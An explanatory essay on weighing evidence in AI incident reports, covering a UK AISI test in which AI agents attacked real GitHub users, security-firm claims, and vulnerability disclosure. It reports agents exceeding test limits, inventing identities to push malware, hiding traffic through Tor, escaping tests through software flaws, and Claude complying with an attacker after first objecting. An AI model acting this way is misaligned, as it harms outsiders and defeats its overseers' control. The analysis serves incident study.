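In *The Illusion of Consensus*, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people notice when agreeing reports share a source. Participants read several articles that mostly agreed on a conclusion. For some, the agreeing articles drew on different primary sources, and for others they all drew on the same one. Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

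Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suspected that participants had been unsure whether the primary sources were independent. In four experiments, they found the same effect when the sources' independence was ambiguous. When they made it clear and compared confidence with a case with no consensus, people gave more weight to separate sources. People can apparently discount repetition, but only if they know where each report came from.

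Much of the early coverage left that unclear. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press story, began by saying that Meta's model had "accessed the internet on its own" and that this was the latest in a series of disclosures about models "going rogue." It quoted Meta on the misconfiguration further down, and near the end it reported Irregular's statement that Anthropic had disclosed the same test-environment issue a week earlier. A reader who stopped after the opening would have counted this as one more case of a laboratory losing control of a model.

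Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, responded to OpenAI's disclosure with "And another one," but also quoted the passage that named Irregular. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler had been more cautious after Anthropic's announcement, writing that two laboratories' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern." The experiments are only loosely comparable to this coverage because they measured confidence in a single conclusion, whereas people reading about Irregular's tests also had to judge how often such incidents happen. A hidden common source can distort that estimate even when every report is true.

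## A government evaluator reports its own incident

On August 4, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its case from Irregular's tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident in tests it had run itself. In 122 runs in late July, it had asked seven models to find protected data inside simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

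In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that an unrelated open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supplied software to its target. It proposed a malicious change to the project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the providers' filters against hacking, so the agents had not needed to break out of anything.

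### A witness who thought the attacker was human

The best outside evidence comes from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for open-source projects to work on. He noticed the malicious change and posted a warning on the project's page. Two accounts operated by Mythos 5 insisted that he was wrong. Reuters (2026) published Demir's story on August 20, after checking it against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

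Demir posted his warning while the agent was still running, at least a week before AISI published anything, so he cannot have taken his facts from its report. He had also run the code in isolation and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to examine it. He therefore corroborates the claims that the change was malicious and that two accounts defended it. He does not corroborate the claim that an AI was responsible, because he had assumed he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

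His account also corrects a detail in AISI's summary, which credited a "human maintainer" with catching the code. Reuters found that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. Further down, AISI did mention a member of the public who had opened the suspicious code in a secure environment. A diagram in the technical report, as described by Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly had access to this person's isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, which is a fair conclusion if a brief intrusion into an environment built for dangerous code doesn't count as harm.

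### What anyone could have looked up

AISI did not name the project or Demir. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* matched the public discussion to the technical report, in which Demir appears as "PERSON_C." The project was a network scanner called myNetwork, and the agent's accounts were miraholt31 and lbrandt-dev. While the discussion was online, anyone could read the proposed change, the argument about it and the maintainer's note closing it for security reasons.

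AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. This protected other users from malicious code but removed evidence, so Reuters had to rely on archived copies. Those copies show only what the accounts did. The agent's private emails, its reasoning and the alert about Tor were never public, so the evidence that Mythos 5 was behind the accounts comes from AISI's own records.

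The quotations also differ slightly. In AISI's diagram, PERSON_C warns that the change "contains malware," but in the archived message quoted by Reuters, the phrase is "a hidden malware dropper." AISI may have paraphrased the message to make Demir harder to identify, or quoted a different one.

### What GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI have said

AISI first reported that GitHub had confirmed violations of its terms of service, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) repeated this. GitHub later told Reuters directly that it had suspended the fake personas under its policies on deceptive behavior and hacking. Because GitHub has its own records of those accounts, its statement corroborates that they existed and engaged in misconduct. GitHub could not have told from those records which model was writing the messages.

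The maintainer's closing note is a second confirmation from direct knowledge, written before AISI's report. Reuters could not reach the maintainer for more.

Anthropic confirmed the incident gradually, over almost three months. On August 4, it told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation. On August 31, before finishing its analysis, it described the incident much as AISI had. On October 23, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This is consistent with AISI's count of ten, because the tenth run was by GPT-5.6 Sol.

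The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers at both organizations analyzed the same unredacted transcripts and discussed their findings with each other, so any gap in those transcripts would have misled both groups. AISI (2026) still described Anthropic's analysis as independent, and Anthropic described AISI's new report the same way.

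Anthropic's judgment of its own model also supports the report. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment." Anthropic could have put most of the blame on AISI, because faulty instructions ruled out the intended route to the solution and made the task very hard or impossible to complete within the rules.

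OpenAI has confirmed the least. Its spokesperson told Axios that independent testing was essential, but Axios reported the comment in connection with Irregular's tests. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, so those claims depend on AISI's account. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received a briefing on the day of the discovery. The briefing came from AISI, so it gave the agency no separate evidence, and the two bodies belong to the same government.

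### Replaying the attack

In August AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the attack with a simulated internet to find out. Long-running agents periodically summarize their work so that they can continue when the full record gets too long. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let Mythos 5 carry on.

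Even with 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It often justified the attack with poor inferences. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

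These experiments make AISI's account of the incident more believable, because the model could have stopped when the evidence changed, and it didn't. Wang and colleagues' offline reconstruction did much the same for the account of the Replit deletion. Anthropic had already found similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in transcripts of the PyPI attack. Those transcripts came from a different test, so they support the claim about the model's reasoning better than rereading AISI's transcripts could.

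Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-5.6 Sol's result makes its reported role in the July incident plausible but does not confirm it.

Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why the newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought better training might have contributed. AISI would not rule out that the newer models had just recognized that they were taking a safety test. AISI's caution is justified because it found that the newer models suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer the training explanation. The disagreement is reassuring in one respect,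 because it shows that the two groups did not reach all the same conclusions after sharing transcripts.

### Whose interests the report served

AISI admitted several failures. It had kept giving agents open internet access without reconsidering the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, some of its instructions were wrong, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. These are statements against interest, and AISI might have been able to avoid making them, because Demir believed he had met a human hacker and GitHub would have had trouble tracing accounts created through Tor to a government laboratory. But the admission was less damaging to AISI than it would have been a month earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed incidents of their own.

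A safety institute may also gain from showing that models are dangerous, since such findings help justify its budget and its access to unreleased models. AISI wrote that the behavior was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that it had surfaced the behavior in "a controlled evaluation." The second phrase gives AISI too much credit, because its agents were sending malicious files to strangers and a general security alarm exposed them. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the earlier incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models. AISI has no model to sell, so that particular suspicion doesn't apply to it.

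AISI wants to look competent and necessary, and blaming the model helps it do both. Its admissions about the test setup are easy to believe because they go against those interests. Its claims that the deception was novel and severe need more outside support, since AISI benefits from them. Anthropic has provided some support for the claim of severity, against its own interest. The claim of novelty is harder to check, because AISI based it on what it had seen before, and other laboratories may not have published everything they have seen.

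### Details that somebody could contradict

AISI's report and Irregular's post of the same month both describe agents that reached real systems during a test, but they differ greatly in detail.

| Detail | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Named the two responsible, but not the other five it tested | No full list |
| Number | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | "A handful of cases" |
| Dates of the activity | July 25 to 28 | None |
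| Detection | Morning of July 28; all runs stopped within an hour | None |
| Notices | Told GitHub and the GitHub users involved before publishing, and contacted others affected | States that affected parties were notified |

Such details can make a report more reliable even if no second organization ever comments. Suppose that a detail is false, and let d be the probability that somebody would publicly contradict it. Assume also that nobody would contradict a true one. The likelihood ratio of hearing no contradiction is then

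1 ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 70%, the ratio is 3.3, slightly higher than the ratio for one independent confirmation in the earlier worked example. If nobody outside could detect the error, d is zero and the ratio is 1, so the detail doesn't make the report more reliable, however exact it is.

Naming the models makes AISI's report more reliable by this measure, because Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had good reason to object to a false accusation. OpenAI's silence about the two actions attributed to its models is therefore mild evidence that AISI was right. Irregular did not name its customers, so they had no accusation to deny. AISI also gave dates, which GitHub, the maintainer and Demir could have contradicted because they all knew when the agent had been active. AISI's claim to have notified people was similarly easy to contradict, and Demir confirmed that AISI had contacted him.

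However, only AISI's own logs could show that the one-hour figure for stopping the runs was wrong, and that figure makes the institute look good. Outsiders can check the counts only in part, since Anthropic could check the runs involving Mythos 5, but the public cannot.

AISI also published the instructions it gave the agents. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not done so for their own incidents. After reading the instructions, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes and did not seem to have broken any rules. That conclusion is too lenient, because according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where the faulty instructions ruled it out. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising," given the open internet access and the missing filters. Readers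 could make these judgments themselves because AISI disclosed the test setup.

### Nineteen actions, ten runs or one evaluation

AISI warned that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents." Most belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and some were preparatory steps, such as setting up accounts. Counting actions helps assess what the agents did, but it exaggerates how often they misbehaved.

The number of runs affected is a better guide to frequency. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of all runs: 21% of those with Mythos 5, 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run may therefore have made it more likely in another, so the percentages should not be used to estimate how the models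 behave elsewhere. If the unsanctioned actions are counted by cause, like the Irregular incidents, they were a single failure.

Headlines described the incident at all three sizes. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* used AISI's count accurately, but Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* described the actions as 19 instances of attempted attacks. AISI was partly to blame for the confusion, because its technical report also used "instances," though for unsanctioned actions in general. Constantin's subheading gave nine of 43 runs, which covers only Mythos 5. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* gave no number, and iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, a version of the Reuters story, referred to one hacking attempt. Scientific American was more careful, explaining that one agent was responsible for most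 of the behavior and the other had taken "a couple" of actions.

The incident was in the news again on August 20 and October 23, so a casual reader could have counted it three times. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), a database entry that an AI wrote from press reports, introduced a new error by stating that a British government lab had developed the AI. Reuters had written that the lab "unleashed" it.

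## Security firms' claims that were withdrawn, corrected or disputed

The providers and evaluators in the earlier cases reported on their own models or their own tests. Often, though, the first report comes from a security firm that a client called in after an attack or whose researchers were looking for new malware. The firm usually sells protection against the threat it describes. For three such claims from 2025 and 2026, someone else had information the firm lacked or disagreed about what it had found.

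### The 80% figure

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Michael Siegel directs a cybersecurity research center at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Sander Zeijlemaker was an affiliate there. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI software for managing cyber risk, and one of them co-founded it.

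The authors reached the figure by counting 2,811 ransomware incidents and attributing 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to eight groups they described as using AI. An incident counted toward the 2,272 if one of those groups was behind it, whatever tools the group had used. The body of the paper describes these attacks as "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", but its title calls them "AI-driven". The title makes a much stronger claim, because a group could use AI only to polish its ransom notes.

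The paper's own tables reveal a second problem.

| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Overview by the US cybersecurity agency CISA |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA overview |
| Play | 340 | Not counted as using AI |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | Not counted as using AI |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA overview |
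| ALPHV | 155 | CISA overview |
| Cactus | 93 | A security firm's account of stopping the ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | A record of one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Research calling it an "alleged" AI-powered group |
| **Total** | **2,811** | |

The total of 2,811 "recorded ransomware events" equals the number of incidents by these ten groups in 2024. It excludes all other ransomware gangs, so the percentage could not have measured AI's share of all attacks. The heading of the paper's table also describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

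The cited sources are weak too. The source for Akira is a prediction about 2025, which cannot show what Akira did in 2024. The source for FunkSec is the most direct, but FunkSec accounted for under 3% of the incidents. For their longer list of 29 groups, the authors cited a collection on GitHub and Microsoft's February 2024 report. Microsoft's report covered five state-linked groups and none of the ten gangs in the table.

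Safe Security had closer ties to MIT than the title page showed. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board*, an undated web page, lists Siegel as a member, while the paper gives only his MIT posts. The firm's *About Us* page mentions joint research with MIT in 2018. The authors cited a post on the firm's blog when they recommended AI-driven risk measurement, which the firm sells. According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us*, member companies provide most of the MIT center's research money, each paying $35,000 to $120,000 a year, but the page does not show whether Safe Security is a member.

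None of this shows that anyone adjusted the figure to please the firm. But MIT's name on the paper was not a second confirmation, because all four authors relied on the same incidents and the same list of groups. Readers could reasonably have assumed that the university had checked the company's work. That September, Sivesind (2025) called the paper a "joint study" in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and said that its statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data."

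Later that year Kevin Beaumont, who went on to criticize Anthropic's espionage report, publicly called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He monitored many of those groups and said that the claim was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the method. In 2017 Hutchins had stopped the WannaCry outbreak, which the paper named as an example of an AI-powered attack.

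Beaumont's objection added evidence because he had observed the groups himself. Anyone could have found the faulty total without him by adding up the table. Yet Sivesind repeated the paper's figure without question five months after it came out.

MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews." Siegel said its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it," and that companies could prepare. The second point is nearly a concession, because the paper had already offered a measurement to two decimal places. Techzine reported that MIT also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title. The post, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now has an editor's note saying that references to the paper are gone, but neither this note nor the one about the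 paper says that the figure was wrong.

TechRadar and Techzine both added that Google's AI search summary described the 80% figure as unsupported. This is not an independent check, because such summaries draw on web pages, which by then may have included the critics' own posts.

### PromptLock

On August 27, 2025, ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, sent prepared prompts to a freely available language model. The model wrote malicious scripts in real time, and the program decided whether to copy the victim's files or encrypt them. ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept (a demonstration rather than a working criminal tool) but said the threat was "very real."

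ESET found the PromptLock code on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files, after researchers at New York University uploaded it there. They had built the prototype, called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, and their upload started the confusion, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

ESET could tell from the file what the code did, but not who had written it or why. The university team knew both. In its statement, the team confirmed that the prototype used a language model in the way ESET had described, and corrected the impression that criminals had begun using such a tool.

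The university team's claim to have written PromptLock is believable. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reported that the team had published a paper on its prototype at about the time of ESET's announcement. To take credit falsely, the team would have had to build a matching program and write it up within days. ESET also had the samples and could compare them with the published work. In an update dated September 3, ESET (2025) wrote that the prototype "closely resembles" what it had found.

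NYU's and ESET's accounts differ on a minor point of timing. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned the ransomware's origin two days after its announcement, but ESET issued its update a week after its press release. Security Boulevard also places the contact between NYU and ESET in the week of the update, so the university's "two days" is probably wrong.

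The university and ESET also disagree about what ESET had discovered. The university says PromptLock was "not actual malware," while ESET maintained in its update that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET's position is defensible if ransomware means any code that can lock files for ransom, but most people who read about the first AI-powered ransomware would have assumed that a crime had taken place. Neither organization reported any harm or unauthorized act, so PromptLock does not qualify as an AI incident.

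ESET deserves credit for its caution on the first day and for publishing the correction at the top of its original post. Other outlets that ran the story had to correct their own copies. Infosecurity Magazine added the university's explanation to its article as an update, which helps new readers but not those who had already read it.

### The Mexican government and Claude

In February 2026 the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that an unknown attacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. According to the news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude objected at first, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government computers. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that Claude had also written thousands of reports listing which internal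 targets to attack next and which credentials to use (Engadget, *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, 2026).

The reported figures for the breach of Mexican government agencies changed over time. Early accounts described a campaign of about a month and 150 gigabytes of stolen data. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) put the number of agencies at ten or more. Gambit later counted nine government bodies, dated the campaign from late December to mid-February, and attributed about 75% of the commands run remotely to Claude, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The two counts may be compatible, because ThaiCERT's included a financial institution.

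The claimed number of stolen identities, more than 195 million, exceeds Mexico's population of roughly 130 million. The records could still be genuine if they include companies, people who have died or duplicates, but they cannot describe 195 million living Mexicans. gu-log's blog post *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026) missed this and joked about the faces of "two hundred million people."

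Anthropic and OpenAI responded to reporters, and several Mexican bodies issued denials, which gu-log collected. Their statements cover different parts of Gambit's account.

| Part of the claim | Response | Records behind the response |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker misused Claude | Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts | Its own account records, which Gambit did not have |
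| The attacker also used ChatGPT | OpenAI confirmed attempts and banned accounts, but said its tools refused | Its own account records |
| The attacker entered the federal tax authority | The authority denied finding any evidence of a breach | Its own logs |
| The attacker entered the electoral institute | The institute denied finding unauthorized access in recent months | Not stated |
| The attacker entered the state government of Jalisco | Jalisco denied it and said that only federal systems had been breached | Not stated |
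| The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data | No specific confirmation | None |
| Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands | No specific confirmation | None |

Anthropic's statement corroborates the first part. The company started from Gambit's report but could check the accounts itself, and admitting that a criminal had used its model was against its interest. OpenAI's admission is narrower. A summary by the security company CovertSwarm lists ChatGPT as a tool for researching how to move through networks and avoid detection, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its tools refused. ChatGPT may have answered some requests because they looked harmless. Comparing the logged prompts Gambit recovered with OpenAI's records could settle this.

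Jalisco's statement does not confirm that the federal government lost data, because Jalisco does not run the federal systems and gave no sign of having seen their logs. It was probably repeating the news while shifting blame away from itself.

### When part of a claim stands in for all of it

A provider can confirm that somebody misused its model without knowing whether the attack worked. The probability that both parts of the claim are true is

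P(misused and stolen) = P(misused) × P(stolen | misused)

Suppose a reader starts with a 60% chance that the attacker misused Claude and, if so, a 50% chance that the attacker stole an agency's data with its help. The chance of both is 30%. Anthropic's confirmation raises the chance of misuse to nearly 100%, so the chance of both rises to about 50%. The confirmation alone cannot raise it further, because Anthropic's records do not settle whether the attacker stole the data. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude told its users about stolen passwords that did not work.

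The agency then denies finding a breach. If an agency that had lost data would say this 60% of the time, and one that had not would say it 95% of the time, the chance of theft falls from 50% to 39%. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows how a confirmation and a denial can both be honest and still leave it unclear whether data was stolen. Gambit's being right about the accounts is some reason to trust it about the theft, but a firm can identify an attacker's accounts correctly and still overestimate what the attacker took.

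Each denial also covers only the systems of the body that made it. Gambit had named nine victims, so the three denials do not cover all the Mexican government break-ins it reported. Likewise, proof of a break-in at one agency would not confirm break-ins at the other eight.

Many accounts did not separate the parts of the claim. CovertSwarm's list of "Key Facts" includes the theft of 150 gigabytes and, a few lines later, "Anthropic confirmed the activity." Readers would naturally assume that "the activity" includes the theft. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), which has an AI-written explanation, acknowledged the official denials but classified the breach as actual harm because "the report and expert analysis" supported it. If the experts were relying on Gambit's report, their analysis was not a second source.

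The coverage also had fewer sources than it seemed to. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) and an entry in the AI Incident Database contain the same passage, including OpenAI's statement, so they are two copies of one news story. VPNCentral was more careful. It looked for a public post by Anthropic or OpenAI about the case, found none, and told readers that the providers' confirmation came only through the press. VPNCentral got that confirmation from Dark Reading, a security news site, which got it from Bloomberg.

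### Incentives on both sides

A security firm benefits when its findings are dramatic. Safe Security sold defenses against the threat in its paper, and a young company such as Gambit can become widely known by exposing a break-in at a government. The organizations involved have an interest in a finding that looks minor, because a tax authority that admits losing citizens' records faces political trouble and an AI provider may lose customers.

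When two parties with opposite motives disagree, readers learn more from what each concedes against its own interest than from taking the midpoint of their claims. If Gambit counts nine breached agencies and the agencies count none, their opposite motives do not make four or five more likely. Concessions of this kind include Anthropic's confirmation that an attacker had misused Claude and ESET's description of its own discovery as a proof of concept.

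Security firms' reports deserve attention even though the firms profit from fear. The firms find many attacks that victims miss, because victims give them access to their systems and the firms' products collect traces from many networks at once. Gambit told the providers about misuse of their models, and OpenAI thanked it for its "outreach." A firm's reputation also limits how far it can exaggerate, at least when other specialists can examine the same material. Any rival with access to the PromptLock samples could have exposed a false description of the code. When only the firm holds the logs, outsiders are much less likely to catch an exaggeration, so the firm's commercial motive deserves more weight.

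### How the errors came to light

Others were able to refute the MIT paper because it gave enough detail to check and because Beaumont already followed the groups it named. ESET's mistake was discovered because the university researchers who wrote the code saw the news and wanted to claim it as theirs. Criminals who had written the same program would have had no reason to come forward, and a more embarrassed university might have kept quiet.

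PromptLock's origin took about a week to emerge, and the 80% figure lasted for months before it was corrected, even though the numbers needed to refute it were published with it. In the calculation for the British institute's report, a detail became more believable if nobody contradicted it although somebody could have. These cases suggest that people must also have had time to object. A few days without objections add little credibility, particularly if the people who could object have not yet read the announcement.

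These three cases cannot show how often security firms are wrong. We know about them because somebody objected, so they leave out claims that were correct and wrong claims that nobody checked. Gambit's claim should not be counted as an error either, since nobody has shown that the firm's main finding was false.

Gambit and the Mexican agencies could still make progress on their dispute without publishing citizens' data. Gambit recovered the attacker's prompts, and the agencies hold server logs. If Gambit gave an agency the times of a few commands but not the commands, the agency could report what it had recorded at those times. A match would be strong evidence because the agency could not have copied the answer, which is also why the host name was strong evidence in the Hugging Face case. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because the attacker might have deleted the entries.

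## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure: confirmation by reproducing a flaw

The mistakes about PromptLock and AI-driven ransomware came to light because somebody happened to object after publication. The software industry has a procedure for checking reports of flaws before publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor tests the report and fixes the flaw before either of them publishes.

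### From private report to public record

A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to repeat the attack.
2. The vendor tries the attack on its own copy of the product. If the attack fails, the vendor asks for more detail or rejects the report.
3. The vendor works out which versions have the flaw, writes a fix, and repeats the attack to check that the fix stops it.
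4. An authorized organization assigns a CVE number (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name.
5. The vendor releases the fix with a public advisory, which usually credits the finder.

The finder normally sets a deadline so that the vendor can't suppress the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, and its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between.

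Some flaws affect many vendors, often because their products contain the same code. If one vendor publishes early, it exposes the others' customers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the vendors together and record whether each is affected. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes guidelines for such cases. If twenty vendors report that they are affected, readers learn how far the flaw has spread, because each vendor knows its own product. But it is still one flaw, just as the fault in Irregular's test environment was one fault at four laboratories.

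### Why reproduction is stronger than agreement

A vendor that reproduces a flaw doesn't have to take the finder's word for it, because it has seen the attack work on its own machine. The vendor usually hopes the attack will fail, since a real flaw costs money to fix and may embarrass the company. An announcement that the attack worked is therefore a statement against the vendor's interest, based on its own test.

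Reproducing the flaw is necessary because many reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year described real vulnerabilities. About 20% looked like worthless text written by AI. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By that spring, Stenberg said the problem had become the large number of AI-assisted reports, many of which were good.

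Suppose a report has a 5% chance of being right, as at curl in 2025. Suppose also that a vendor would reproduce a real flaw 90% of the time and would mistakenly think it had reproduced a false one 1% of the time (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 90, so a successful reproduction raises the probability from 5% to 83%. One of the ordinary confirmations in the earlier example, with a ratio of 3, would raise it only to 14%. Outweighing one reproduction would take five such confirmations, all independent.

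Reproduction still depends partly on the finder, because the vendor follows the finder's instructions. If the finder turned off a protection that most customers leave on, a vendor that copied the setup would see the attack succeed, and both could overestimate the danger. A failed attempt can also mislead, because the vendor may have tested a different version or given up too early.

### What a CVE number shows

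A CVE number does not prove that anybody reproduced the flaw. Several hundred organizations can assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors that assign them for their own products. They can assign a number based on the information they have, without running the attack, and can reserve one before anyone publishes the details.

In August 2023 a CVE record appeared for a bug in curl that the developers had fixed in 2019 and did not consider a security problem. Nobody had consulted them about the record. The US government's vulnerability database first rated the bug's severity 9.8 out of 10. After Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected, the record was marked "disputed" and the database lowered its rating to 3.3.

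The CVE program marks a record as disputed when a vendor or another party challenges whether the problem is a vulnerability. The record stays public, so readers can see that the parties disagree. The program can also reject a record, which means nobody should use its number. Few news reports on AI incidents have anything like the disputed mark, which would have suited the Mexican agencies' denials.

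curl became a numbering authority in January 2024, which gave its developers more control over records about their own software. The same power could let a less honest vendor resist a valid report, although a finder can appeal to the CVE program.

### The flaws OpenAI reported to JFrog

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test through flaws in JFrog's Artifactory software. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on July 6, 2026, and the companies later worked together to reproduce the flaws. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) does not describe that work, but JFrog wrote there that it had "developed, validated, and released a fix." It could hardly have validated a fix without first making the attack work. JFrog also conceded that its product had flaws it had not known about, though it promoted its speed in repairing them.

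Several CVE records for Artifactory appeared on July 27. At least three of them named OpenAI researchers as the reporters, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. Another record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026), credits an OpenAI researcher as the finder and rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10. Both of its references lead to JFrog's own pages, so a reader who looks up the record will find JFrog's confirmation again rather than a new one.

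NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) ("Vulnerabilities fixed in JFrog Artifactory") is an advisory that the Dutch government's cyber security center issued on July 31. Its three references are two JFrog pages and OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face incident. Nothing in them suggests that the center tested the flaws itself, though the advisory was useful to Dutch organizations that had to install the fix.

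JFrog's reproduction also did not show which flaws the agents had used. ToolsLib (2026) noted in late July that nobody had publicly explained which flaws the agents exploited or how they combined them.

JFrog described the timing more favorably to both companies than the evidence supports. It wrote that OpenAI had reported the flaws "immediately," and added in August that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event." According to OpenAI, agents had been exploiting flaws in Artifactory since late May, and responders did not discover that someone had gained administrator access until July 5, so "immediately" is accurate only if counted from that day. On July 8 agents began to exploit a separate, previously unknown flaw. Even a perfect fix for the flaw reported on July 6 would not have closed it. Validating a fix shows that a known attack no longer works,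 but not that the product is safe.

### Behavior that does not repeat

Ordinary software usually does the same thing when it receives the same input. An AI model may misbehave in one run and not in the next, so a vendor that tries a reported problem a few times and sees nothing has learned little. If a behavior appears with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

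1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the behavior appears | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 5 |
| 12%, the rate at which Mythos 5 still attacked after AISI told it not to | 24 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 23,500, the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's first search of its test records | About 70,400 |

OpenAI opened a bug bounty for safety problems in March 2026. To qualify, an attack that hijacks one of its agents has to work at least half the time. A rule like this keeps testing short, since five runs will usually be enough to reproduce the attack. But it excludes rare behavior, which can still happen every day in a product that handles millions of conversations.

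Fixes are hard to confirm for the same reason. If a provider retrains a model and the problem does not recur in 100 runs, the provider can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Providers also replace their models often, so a finder may not be able to repeat the attack because the version that misbehaved is gone. METR had this problem at OpenAI, where it could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage.

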